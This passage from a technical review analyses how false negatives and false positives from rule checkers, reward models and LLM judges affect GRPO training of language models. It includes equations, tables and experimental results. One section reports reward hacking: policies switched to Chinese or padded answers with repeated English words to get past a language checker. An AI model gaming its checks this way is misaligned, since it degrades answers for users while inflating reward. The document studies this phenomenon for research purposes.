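The researchers looked for faults in the rubrics themselves by comparing a policy before and after training with a strong judge. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained version. Without the rubric, judges preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts, according to Gupta and Joshi. The gains were mostly in completeness and in criteria that reward particular content, while accuracy and concision declined. A short, accurate response can therefore score below a longer and worse one even if the judge's verdict on every criterion is correct.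 Neither the experiment nor Gupta and Joshi's survey shows how often rubrics omit a valid approach. The survey does include a hint that the knowledge behind a rubric matters. Policies scored 32.0 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written without reference answers, and 35.9 when the rubrics were written with them.

Criteria can also overlap. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, 2026) tested eight LLM judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations from a long report on 25 topics. They had deliberately altered about 60% of the claims. For each pair, each judge gave one verdict on whether the source was relevant to the claim and another on whether it supported the claim. A panel of six models proposed the correct labels, and a human reviewer checked them all and settled disagreements.

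One altered claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook, which correctly describes it as infinite. The citation should pass on relevance and fail on support. But the instructions for judging relevance also mentioned whether the source supported the claim, so a judge could reasonably fail the citation on both. This overlap was the most common source of disagreement about relevance. According to the final labels, 79.3% of the citations were relevant, but the eight judges passed only between 42.9% and 72.0%, so the strictest judge rejected at least 45% of the relevant citations. Clearer instructions might fix much of this without changing the judge.

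### Checks that depend on a later step

Some checkers judge an output indirectly, by using it in a later step and rewarding it if that step succeeds. The translation reward of Liu and colleagues works this way, and it can fail a good translation because the translated problem is hard.

Suppose that, after a good output, each attempt at the later step succeeds with probability s. If the checker allows k independent attempts and requires one success, then:

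FNR = (1 − s)^k

With four attempts, the false negative rate is 6% when each attempt has a 50% chance of success and 66% when each has a 10% chance. So a checker that recognizes success perfectly can still reject most good outputs on difficult tasks.

Rewards based on formal proof can also reject correct answers. A system can translate an answer into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and reward the answer if it finds a proof. A correct answer fails if the translation is faulty or the search for a proof is too short. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that found several kinds of defects, including statements that were impossible to prove. For those statements, s is zero, so extra attempts don't help.

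Even an ordinary answer checker must find the final answer in a response before comparing it with the key, and this extraction can fail. Changing the extraction method can move scores on MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

### Do rules reject and judges accept?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that whether a checker errs by rejecting good answers or accepting bad ones depends on what it checks and who built it. Researchers often say that rules make the first kind of error and LLM judges the second. The results on MATH-500 and those of the weak rubric judges fit this description, but Gupta and Joshi found too many exceptions to treat it as a law.

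Some reward models mainly reject correct answers, while others mainly accept wrong ones. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) tested two reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a third on programming tasks. They took correct answers, introduced errors into half of them, and converted each model's score into a pass or fail. AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of the correct mathematical answers and accepted only 2.0% of the corrupted ones. The programming model, RM-Mistral-7B, mainly made the opposite error, accepting corrupted answers. The mathematics sample had about 750 correct answers, so the sampling error in AceMath's FNR is only a few percentage points. However, the corrupted answers may have been easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes, and a different pass mark would have changed both rates.

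| Checker | Task | Good outputs rejected | Bad outputs accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | Cai and colleagues |
| Exact-match rule | Japanese mathematics (Qwen3-8B) | 64.2% | 0% | Zhou, Jiang and Zhou |
| LLM judge | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | Cai and colleagues |
| LLM judge (GPT-5.4-mini) | Factual support of citations | 18.3% | 14% | Leung and colleagues |
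| LLM judge (GPT-OSS-120B) | Factual support of citations | 47.0% | 2% | Leung and colleagues |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | GSM8K | 39.2% | 2.0% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Reward model (Llama3.1-8B-ORM) | GSM8K | 32.4% | 21.6% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Reward model (RM-Mistral-7B) | Programming | 23.3% | 53% | El Mansouri and colleagues |

The false positive rates for the two citation judges can be calculated from their published FNRs, their F1 scores (a combined measure of accuracy) and the number of supported citations. These two judges are the clearest exception to the rule that LLM judges mostly accept. They agreed with the correct labels almost equally well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.59 for GPT-OSS-120B, but GPT-OSS-120B rejected nearly half of the supported citations and GPT-5.4-mini fewer than one in five. A developer who chose between them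 on overall agreement would not know which kind of error the policy would train on.

The judges' instructions may explain some of this strictness. Judges had to fail a claim if its facts were contradicted, missing or unverifiable, so a doubtful case counted as a failure. They caught between about 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of alteration. Leung and colleagues conclude that the judges' main fault in assessing factual support was rejecting good citations. However, the test used a single report full of planted errors, and the rates could be different for a policy's own citations.

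While rules that require a particular form tend to reject good outputs, rules that test only part of what matters tend to accept bad ones. Unit tests, for example, check a program on a limited number of inputs, so a wrong program can pass by getting those inputs right. Gupta and Joshi report that measured success rates fell by up to 28.9% when researchers gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests. One configuration of a mathematics checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

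Whether a judge looks lenient or strict also depends on whether one counts errors or compares error rates. On factual support, GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 21 of 115 supported citations and wrongly accepted about 71 of 509 unsupported ones. It looks lenient by count because unsupported citations were so common that most of its errors were false positives. But it was more likely to misjudge a supported citation (an FNR of 18%) than an unsupported one (a false positive rate of 14%). A policy that seldom succeeds also produces mostly bad outputs, so a judge that looks lenient early in training may be rejecting a large share of the few good ones.

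## What a wrong rejection does to the policy update

When a judge rejects a good rollout, GRPO gives it the advantage of a bad one. Because each advantage depends on the rewards of the whole group, the mistake also changes the update for every other rollout in that group.

### One wrong rejection in a group of eight

In the earlier group of eight rollouts, a perfect checker gives the four good ones an advantage of +1 and the four bad ones −1. If the judge wrongly rejects one of the good ones, three rollouts have a reward of 1 and five have 0, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484.

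accepted good rollouts: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29

rejected good rollout and all bad ones: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77

The update now penalizes the rejected rollout as much as each of the four bad ones. The other three good rollouts get a larger advantage because successes look rarer, and the bad ones get a milder penalty. The average advantage is (3 × 1.29 − 0.77) / 4 = +0.77 for the four good rollouts and −0.77 for the bad ones. The gap between these averages has fallen from 2 to 1.55, and it keeps shrinking as the judge rejects more good rollouts.

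| Good rollouts rejected | Accepted good | Rejected good | Bad | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | +1.00 | – | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 of 4 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 1.55 |
| 2 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.15 |
| 3 of 4 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0.76 |
| 4 of 4 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There is a shortcut to the last column. GRPO subtracts the same mean from every reward and divides by the same standard deviation, so the gap in average advantage is the gap in average reward divided by the standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1, the gap in average reward is Youden's J:

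average gap = J / standard deviation

If the judge rejects one good rollout, it accepts 75% of the good rollouts and none of the bad ones. So J is 0.75, and 0.75 / 0.484 = 1.55.

The overall size of the advantages does not show whether the judge has made mistakes. As long as the eight rewards are not all equal, normalization makes the squared advantages add up to 8, however many mistakes there are. It does not correct the errors those mistakes cause in the direction of the update.

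### What the penalty does to individual tokens

In basic GRPO, every token of the rejected rollout gets the same negative advantage. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia et al., 2025) derives how such a penalty changes the policy's next-token probabilities. The policy computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token and converts the logits to probabilities. If the sampled token had probability π, the penalty lowers its logit in proportion to 1 − π and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability.

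Suppose that at some point in a good solution, the policy sampled a token with a probability of 60% over alternatives with 30% and 10%. If the judge wrongly rejects the solution, then for every 0.4 the penalty takes off the sampled token's logit, it adds 0.3 to the second token's and 0.1 to the third's. This shifts probability mostly toward the alternatives that were already most likely, which may lead to another good answer or to a mistake. Tokens with a probability near 100%, such as routine grammar, hardly change.

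Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on penalties for wrong answers, and its accuracy on MATH rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, almost as high as the 76.3% it reached with GRPO. Penalties on correct answers probably have a strong effect too, though the experiment did not test them. They also last longer, because a judge that makes random errors keeps penalizing correct answers for as long as the policy produces them, while penalties for a real mistake stop once the policy no longer makes it.

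### Why the useful signal shrinks by J

The table shows what happens in single groups. To see the effect of an error rate, one has to average over many groups. Let p be the share of good outputs, and assume that the judge makes only random errors. The expected rewards are then:

good output: 1 − FNR = FPR + J

bad output: FPR

all outputs: FPR + J · p

Every output earns the FPR on average, whether it is good or bad, and a good output earns J on top. Subtracting the average for all outputs removes the FPR:

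good output: J · (1 − p)

bad output: −J · p

With a perfect checker, the results would be 1 − p and −p, so the errors multiply both by J. For the imaginary judge from the background section, with a J of 0.65 and 60 good outputs out of 100, the average reward was 0.49. That puts good outputs at +0.26 and bad ones at −0.39, compared with +0.40 and −0.60 under a perfect checker. Because the errors scale both values by the same factor, a developer who knows the error rates can try to correct the gradient.

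The false positive rate cancels only on average. In any one group, a false positive rewards a particular bad output and makes it more likely. A higher false positive rate also lowers J.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which the errors also change. For rewards of 0 and 1, it is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the average reward, FPR + J · p. With a judge that has an FNR of 30% and no false positives, the normalized gap between good and bad outputs is 18% smaller than with a perfect checker when the policy succeeds 10% of the time, 27% smaller at 50%, and 57% smaller at 90%. The gap shrinks most on easy prompts because most of the outputs rejected there are good (73% at a 90% success rate), which makes a low reward weak evidence that an output is bad.

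### When a harsh judge does no harm

On a graded scale, taking the same number of points off every rating is harmless, and so is halving every rating, because the standard deviation also halves. In general, if the judge turns each rating r into αr + β, with α > 0, subtracting the mean removes β and dividing by the standard deviation removes α.

Suppose four rollouts deserve ratings of 8, 6, 5 and 5. Their advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. These depend on the order and relative spacing of the ratings within the group, so they stay the same if the judge gives 6, 4, 3 and 3, or 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.5. But if the judge underrates only the best rollout and gives 4, 6, 5 and 5, the advantages become −1.41, +1.41, 0 and 0. The update then penalizes only the best rollout and reinforces only a mediocre one, while the two weakest are no longer penalized.

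With pass/fail rewards, a false negative gives a good output the same reward as the rejected bad ones. The good output gets a lower reward than a bad one only if the judge accepts the bad one.

Harshness also has to apply to every output in the group, including those that another rule scores. In the coding experiments by Plesner and colleagues, a response without a code block got a fixed penalty of −0.25 instead of a test score. If a judge in such a system took half a point off every program, the programs would keep their order, but their lead over responses without a code block would shrink by half a point.

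In one of their designs, Plesner and colleagues applied errors to a whole group at once, using two random draws per group. The first decided whether the checker failed every output that should pass, and the second whether it passed every output that should fail. With an FNR of 30% and an FPR of 10%, and ignoring format penalties, the group's advantages are correct 63% of the time, vanish 34% of the time and reverse 3% of the time. The average signal is 0.63 − 0.03 = 0.60 of the correct one, which is again J. Without false positives, the advantages never reverse, so these false negatives waste data but never penalize a good output. If the same number of false negatives were scattered across rollouts, they would penalize good outputs in every group where another rollout passed.

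### When a whole group is lost

An all-fail group gives no gradient. If a group contains k good rollouts, the judge makes independent errors and there are no false positives, then:

probability of losing the group = FNR^k

If a judge has an FNR of 30% and its errors are independent, the chance that it rejects every good rollout in a group is 30% when the group has one good rollout, 9% with two, 2.7% with three and 0.8% with four. Hard prompts therefore lose the most groups this way, because their groups seldom contain more than one good rollout.

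The share of groups lost depends on the policy's success rate. With eight rollouts per group and a success rate of 5%, 34% of groups contain a good rollout, but only 25% contain one that the judge accepts, so about a quarter of the groups with a good rollout are lost. At a success rate of 50%, the loss is below 3%.

On easy prompts, by contrast, wrong rejections create a gradient where there should be none. If all eight rollouts in a group are good, they should get equal rewards and produce no gradient. With an FNR of 30%, the judge rejects some but not all of them in 94% of such groups. If it rejects one, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. These advantages cancel out over many groups, but they add noise to each update. Developers also use the share of groups with mixed rewards to measure how much of a batch is informative, and this statistic wrongly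 counts these groups as useful.

False positives make false negatives more harmful on hard prompts. Suppose a group has one good rollout and seven bad ones, and the judge has an FNR of 30% and an FPR of 10%. In 14% of such groups, the judge rejects every rollout, so the group contributes nothing to the update. In another 16%, it rejects the good rollout and accepts at least one bad one, so only bad outputs are rewarded.

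Xu and colleagues measured the loss in training runs with eight rollouts per prompt and a rule-based checker. Early in training, the checker marked every rollout wrong for 50% of prompts, but when language models relabelled the rollouts, only 35% of prompts had no correct rollout. So the checker rejected every rollout for about 23% of the prompts that had a correct one. The difference narrowed later in training, which is consistent with groups containing more correct rollouts by then.

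The formula underestimates how many groups are lost with a checker like this one, which tends to misjudge several rollouts for the same prompt together. In the extreme case, a checker rejects either all the good rollouts for a prompt or none, so an FNR of 30% loses 30% of groups whether they contain one good rollout or seven.

### How the errors add up over training

Rad and colleagues turned these single updates into an equation for the whole course of training on one prompt. Let b be the share of bad outputs (1 − p), η the learning rate, t the number of updates and σ the standard deviation of the rewards:

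db/dt = −η · (J / σ) · b²(1 − b)²

J / σ is the gap between good and bad from the earlier calculation. The factor b(1 − b) appears twice. The first limits how far the logit for "bad" moves, because the policy learns from contrasts between good and bad outputs, and these are rare when nearly all its outputs are good or nearly all are bad. The second comes from converting the logit to a probability, since the same change in a logit moves a probability of 50% much further than one of 1% or 99%.

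Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, the share of bad outputs falls toward zero.
- If J is zero, there is no systematic change.
- If J is below zero, bad outputs take over.

In this equation, b does not change if it is exactly 0 or 1, so a policy that never produces a good output for a prompt cannot learn to produce one from that prompt, even with a perfect checker. Learning is fastest at a success rate of 50% with a perfect checker, and at about 47% with an FNR of 30% and no false positives.

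For any J above zero, the equation predicts that training reaches the same end point as it would with perfect rewards, and errors change only how long that takes. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". In their coding experiments with randomly flipped verdicts, accuracy changed in the direction the sign of J predicted, but the runs lasted only 1,410 steps, too short to show whether noisy and clean training reach the same end point.

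False negatives slow late training far more than early training. With a perfect judge, the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, shrinks as bad outputs become rare, so each remaining bad output gets a very large penalty. If the judge also rejects good outputs at random, σ cannot fall to zero, and the few bad outputs no longer stand out among the rejected ones. Late in training, the share of bad outputs then falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates, compared with 1/t² when the false negative rate (FNR) is zero. Cutting that share to a hundredth therefore takes 100 times as many updates with false negatives, but 10 times as many without them.

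Solving the equation for a judge with a 20% FNR and no false positives shows how large the difference becomes. Half of the outputs are bad at the start of training, and times are in units of 1/η.

| Share of bad outputs falls to | Perfect checker | FNR of 20% | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 7.9 | 1.5 times |
| 1% | 20 | 57 | 2.9 times |
| 0.1% | 63 | 511 | 8 times |

Rad and colleagues give a simpler rule: training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps. The rule ignores the change in σ, so for the judge in the table, which has a J of 0.8, it predicts a slowdown of 1.25 times at every stage. That estimate is fairly accurate early in training but poor near the end. Rad and colleagues also found that two judges with the same J can train a policy at different speeds when one makes mostly false negatives and the other mostly false positives.

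### Does TinyV prove that learning is slower?

Xu and colleagues also tried to prove in *TinyV* that false negatives slow learning. They measure how much each step changes the policy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy's probability distributions before and after the step. Their theorem states that this divergence is larger at every step with correct rewards than with false negatives.

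The proof assumes that the success rate under correct rewards is higher than the rate under false negatives, rises at every step and never doubles in a single step. It also requires the difference between the two rates to stay the same at every step, which the paper does not state. This condition is odd for a theorem about slower learning, because it means that both rates rise by the same amount.

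The conclusion can fail under that condition. In the model behind the proof, a step changes only the balance between accepted and rejected outputs, so the KL divergence depends only on the success rates. The divergence is 0.022 for a step from 30% to 40% and 0.026 for a step from 20% to 30%, so the policy with the lower success rate has moved further. This case is missing from the proof because of an algebra mistake: a term treated as always positive is negative whenever the earlier success rate is below 50%.

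Even a correct proof would have shown only that correct rewards move the policy further, not that they improve it more. The better reasons to expect slower learning are the smaller reward gap between good and bad outputs and the loss of whole groups, which Xu and colleagues measured directly.

### Where the theory stops applying

The equation of Rad and colleagues assumes small updates, fresh rollouts for each update and random errors. It allows the error rates, and therefore J, to change during training. But it uses the true mean and standard deviation of the rewards, while GRPO estimates both from eight or sixteen rollouts. The equation therefore leaves out all-fail groups and probably underestimates the damage on hard prompts. Small groups also make the policy fluctuate around the predicted path, by an amount inversely proportional to the square root of the group size.

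*Clipping* makes little difference if updates are small. It acts only when a token's probability has changed by more than a set ratio since sampling, so it has no effect on the first update, before any probability has changed. But many systems reuse a batch for several updates. Plesner and colleagues show that once probabilities leave the permitted range, errors no longer just multiply the expected signal by J, because an extra term pulls the probabilities back toward the range. Adam, the optimizer they used, also rescales each gradient by the size of recent ones, so halving the signal doesn't necessarily halve the step.

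A KL penalty changes where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there. It pulls the policy back toward a reference model, and training settles where this pull balances the push from the rewards. False negatives weaken the push, so training settles closer to the reference model. Suppose half of the reference model's outputs are bad and the learning rate in the equation is ten times the strength of the penalty. Training then settles at about 7% bad outputs with a perfect checker, but at about 13% with an FNR of 20% and no false positives, and further training doesn't help. "Rate, not fate" therefore holds only without a KL penalty, or approximately with a very weak one. Zhu and colleagues note that many developers now use a very small penalty or none.

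*Systematic errors* undermine the theory most, because a single J no longer describes the judge. Suppose a judge rejects every good answer in a certain format and accepts 10% of bad answers. On four prompts in five, the policy's good answers use other formats and the judge accepts them all, so J is 0.9. On the remaining fifth, the policy's good answers all use the rejected format, so the judge accepts none of them but still accepts 10% of the bad ones, and J is −0.1. The average J across prompts is still high, at 0.7, but on that fifth of prompts training pushes the policy toward bad answers.

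Whether it ends up there depends on what else the policy can do. If the policy sometimes writes good answers to those prompts in an accepted format, those answers earn the highest rewards and can become more common. The policy might also learn the accepted format from other prompts, since they all train the same parameters. The equation treats each prompt separately, so it can't be used to predict how often this happens.

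## What happens to training when good outputs are rejected

In most controlled experiments, false negatives slowed training but did little lasting damage. Final accuracy was lower when training ended before the policy could catch up, when the checker repeated the same mistake on the same problem, or when the policy could not write a good answer that the checker would accept. Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments with rule-based checkers, unit tests or artificially flipped rewards, not LLM judges.

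### Random rejections in arithmetic training

Egashira and colleagues ran the most controlled test, because they knew the correct answer to every problem and chose which correct answers the checker would reject. The task was to add and subtract long decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with a close variant of GRPO for 500 steps, using 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem. Each trained model then answered each of 500 new problems 16 times.

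| Checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy | OLMo3-7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random errors, FNR of 20% | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Random errors, FNR of 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without a displayed formula | 85.1% | 84.6% |

Qwen lost at most 1.5 points, even when the checker rejected half of all correct answers. OLMo lost 4.3 points when the checker rejected 20% of correct answers and 13.5 points when it rejected half. Egashira and colleagues conclude that moderate random noise delays training without significantly affecting final performance. This fits the Qwen results but not OLMo's 13.5-point loss.

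OLMo's runs with false negatives might still have caught up with more training. The equation from Rad and colleagues in the previous section allows a rough check. For a policy that starts at 16.2% and trains for as long as it would need to reach 93.5% with a perfect checker, the equation predicts about 87% with an FNR of 20% and 77% with an FNR of 50%. The measured scores were slightly higher, at 89.2% and 80.0%, so slower learning alone could explain the whole shortfall. For Qwen, the same calculation predicts only about 65% at an FNR of 50%, far below the measured 84.1%. Qwen's run with the perfect checker had probably stopped improving well before step 500, which gave the slower runs time to catch up.

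The researchers saw the same pattern of delay when they repeated the main runs with three random seeds, tried two other training algorithms, and started from an instruction-tuned model. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, but had the resources for only 250 steps. With this model, the delayed runs finished further behind the clean run, which the researchers attribute to the shorter training.

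### How policies avoid a rejected format

A policy can avoid systematic rejections, though not random ones, by changing how it writes. When the checker rejected every correct answer that contained a displayed formula (one set on its own line), the policies first stopped using such formulas and then improved at arithmetic. Both policies ended within half a point of the clean run. The opposite rule, which rejected correct answers without a displayed formula, lowered OLMo's score by 8.9 points and barely changed Qwen's. The reason for this difference is unclear.

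In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer in English. The FNR started close to 100%, so most groups gave no gradient. But when a single rollout in a group earned a reward, it got a large advantage, so training quickly reinforced whatever had got it past the checker. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo filled its responses with repeated English words, which made the language detector misidentify the language. The FNR then dropped, and accuracy rose after a longer delay than with the format rules.

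Accuracy does not measure the harm from these changes. A model that answers English questions in Chinese, or pads its answers with repeated words, still gets the right number but is worse for most users. An LLM judge that rejects good short answers could similarly make a policy long-winded, and an evaluation that checks only correctness would not detect it.

Some adaptations are harmless. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies learned to put the final answer in the box that a mathematics checker looked for. Adaptation also doesn't always happen quickly. In the short multilingual run by Zhou, Jiang and Zhou described earlier, the gap in the checker's errors between languages did not appear to shrink.

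### Natural false negatives in mathematics

Xu and colleagues used Prime Verifier, the rule checker they had audited, to assign rewards while training Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The models went through 5,000 difficult mathematics questions 12 times, with eight rollouts per question. The checker rejected every correct rollout for many prompts, especially early in training.

Three training runs measured the effect on the trained models. The first used this rule checker, and the second used TinyV, a small language model that rechecks the answers the rule rejects. The third used the rule checker on 5,000 questions from DeepScaleR, whose answers are easy to check because they are mostly plain numbers or simple expressions.

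| Base model | Training questions and checker | HardVerify-Math | Mean of three other benchmarks | Mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard to check, rule only | 58.6% | 49.5% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard to check, rejections rechecked | 68.7% | 49.7% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Easy to check (DeepScaleR), rule only | 53.0% | 47.9% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard to check, rule only | 62.7% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
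| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard to check, rejections rechecked | 69.1% | 56.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Easy to check (DeepScaleR), rule only | 55.8% | 56.9% | 56.6% |

Rechecking raised the overall average by 2.6 points for one model and 2.8 for the other. Most of that gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues built from cases where the rule checker had rejected a correct answer. On the other three benchmarks (MATH, AMC and Olympiad Bench), the average gain was 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a gain on MATH and a loss on Olympiad Bench cancelled out, so the 1.6 points came from four more correct answers on AMC, which has only 83 questions.

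So false negatives mainly hurt the policy on the kinds of question that cause them. The effect may be smaller on ordinary training data, because Xu and colleagues chose training questions that had already produced false negatives. But two features of their comparison make the effect look smaller. The team graded the three standard benchmarks with the same rule checker used in training, which favours a policy that learned which formats the rule accepts. TinyV also makes mistakes, so the runs with rechecking still contained some wrong rewards.

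The DeepScaleR runs tested another way to avoid false negatives: training only on questions that the rule can check. On HardVerify-Math, both models scored about 6 to 7 points lower than their counterparts trained on hard-to-check questions with the faulty rule, so the choice of questions seems to have mattered more than the accuracy of the rewards. On the other benchmarks, the easy-to-check questions helped one model and hurt the other. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the two sets also differ in source and difficulty, and half of HardVerify-Math comes from the same collection as the hard-to-check training questions.

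### Tests that fail correct programs

False negatives also lowered final performance in a programming experiment in *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a report on models trained for mathematics and programming. A program earned a reward of 1 only if it passed every test. The researchers normally discarded problems with unreliable tests, including those with several valid outputs that a simple comparison could not handle. For this experiment, they added problems whose tests they could not confirm or whose official solution failed the tests.

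When the training data included those problems, performance on the evaluation set levelled off early, below the run with clean data. Chen and colleagues suggest that the policy discards a correct algorithm when the tests reject it and then can't use that algorithm on similar problems in the evaluation.

That explanation requires the tests to reject correct programs and accept others for the same problem, for example when a test has the wrong expected output and a program with a matching bug passes. If faulty tests reject every program, the group gives no gradient, and these runs had no KL penalty, so nothing else in the update would have pushed the policy away from the correct algorithm. If the explanation is right, the added problems produced false positives as well as false negatives.

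The other possibility is that the faulty problems took up space in each batch, leaving less room for useful ones. The report doesn't give the number of added problems or the error rate, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The experiment does show that a realistic set of bad tests can cause a plateau, which random rejections did not cause in the arithmetic experiments.

### Errors in single rollouts and in whole groups

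The damage also depends on how errors are distributed within a group. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on 374 short Python problems, with three unit tests per problem and 16 rollouts per group. The reward was the share of tests passed. They flipped 10% of test results in the four patterns described in the background section. The flips turned both passes into fails and fails into passes, so the FNR and FPR were both 10% and the results do not isolate the effect of false negatives.

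| What each flip affects | Qwen3 8B, best score (runs) | GLM4 9B, best score (runs) |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 90.0% (4) | 90.5% (3) |
| Every result for the whole group | 89.1% (6) | 90.0% (3) |
| One test's result for the whole group | 89.3% (2) | 89.1% (1) |
| All results for one rollout | 86.4% (2) | 86.6% (1) |
| One result at a time | 85.4% (2) | 87.5% (1) |

The scores are the average share of tests passed on 90 validation problems. Errors that affected a whole group lowered the score by 0.5 to 1.4 points, while scattered errors lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6. Most of these figures come from one or two runs, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the pattern is the same for both models.

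Part of the reason is that the two patterns affect different numbers of groups. A checker that flips whole groups 10% of the time leaves 90% of groups without errors, while one that flips each rollout independently at the same rate leaves only 19% of groups of 16 without errors (0.9^16).

The difference between scattered and whole-group errors probably grows late in training, when many groups contain only correct programs. In these groups, scattered errors still penalize good outputs, while whole-group errors only remove the gradient, for the reasons given in the previous section.

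Plesner and colleagues also raised the whole-group rate for Qwen3 8B. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the score stayed within one point of the clean runs at rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%. The true losses could be larger, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The best score fell to 81.7% at a rate of 40% and to 59.9% at 50%, where the flipped results carry no information about which programs are correct. The score at 50% was still above the 48.7% the model scored before training, probably because the penalty for leaving out the code block was never flipped, so the policy kept learning the required format.

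The runs at 40% suggest that the policy lost reliability more than ability. The chance that a single program passed all three tests fell from 81.4% to 75.6%. But with 16 attempts per problem, the noisy and clean policies solved the same share of problems, 89.4%.

Some models tolerate such errors better than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although Youden's J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning at worst.

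### When a delay becomes a lower end point

A delay in learning lowers the final score if the training budget runs out before the policy catches up. OLMo's results fit this explanation, both at an FNR of 50% and in the shortened runs with the larger model. Many training schedules make the problem worse by lowering the learning rate toward zero, as Egashira and colleagues did, so a policy that is still behind late in training has little chance to recover. A developer who sees a lower score should check whether accuracy was still rising when the run ended, and whether the learning rate had fallen too low for further progress.

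Training for more steps won't always close the gap, because with a KL penalty, false negatives also change where training settles, as the previous section explained. Gupta and Joshi suggest this as one reason for the large losses that El Mansouri and colleagues found, which ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model and the noise. Those runs used a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes through the data and no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the training setup caused some of the loss.

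More training helps less against persistent errors than against random ones. In the runs by Plesner and colleagues, the policy met each problem about 33 times in 260 steps, and the researchers drew new errors each time. At an error rate of 10%, a typical problem therefore had correct rewards about 30 times out of 33. If 10% of the problems had broken tests instead, about 37 problems would have wrong rewards every time, and further training would only repeat the mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of tests that accept wrong programs, likewise distinguishes random flips, which average out over training because every attempt gets a new draw, from errors built into a test suite, which stay.

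When the checker persistently errs on some problems, the policy may still learn the skill from others. Zhu and Kang tested a severe form of this error by replacing correct reference answers with wrong answers from the model itself. The checker rejected correct answers to those questions and rewarded one specific wrong answer to each. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. These losses reflect both false negatives and false positives, so false negatives alone probably caused a smaller loss.

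The most persistent losses come from checker errors that the policy can't avoid. Qwen could get around the ban on English because it sometimes produced a correct answer that the checker accepted. If a checker rejects every answer to questions on one topic, changing the format or language doesn't help. Egashira and colleagues argue, rather than show in a training run, that training on that topic can then at best plateau. Many natural errors fall between these cases. A policy that loses the reward for answering "odd", as in the TinyV audit, could in principle earn it by using the reference's full wording, but it would first have to produce that wording by chance.

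In the worst case, training stops. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou report a run with Qwen3-4B on prompts in a single language, in which every group had identical rewards at all five recorded steps, so the gradient was zero. They attribute this to a checker that accepts or rejects all the correct answers in a group together. But the prompts may also have been too easy or too hard for the model, which would produce identical rewards even with a perfect checker. A run that mixed languages and difficulty levels had a usable gradient in 5 of 10 steps, but it used Qwen3-8B, so the two runs are not directly comparable.

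### Evidence from LLM judges

None of the experiments above isolates the false negatives of an LLM judge. Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an exact checker, Xu and colleagues used a rule, and Chen and colleagues used unit tests. The table of training outcomes in Gupta and Joshi's survey includes LLM judges, but the errors it lists for them are mainly false positives.

Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model in two training runs. The judge read each program and predicted whether it would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 87.1%, compared with 90.0% with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the model peaked early at 70.4% and then declined to 65.2%. Both judges had a false negative rate below 10%, so false negatives are unlikely to explain the difference. The smaller judge's positive verdicts were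 wrong more often, which points to false positives, but each judge was used in only one run and judged a different policy's programs.

Other experiments with judges measure overall accuracy, which combines the two kinds of error. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, training made policies worse when the judge was at most 81% accurate and improved them when it was at least 92% accurate. The experiments with rules suggest that a judge with 81% accuracy would have very different effects depending on whether it mostly rejects good outputs or mostly accepts bad ones.

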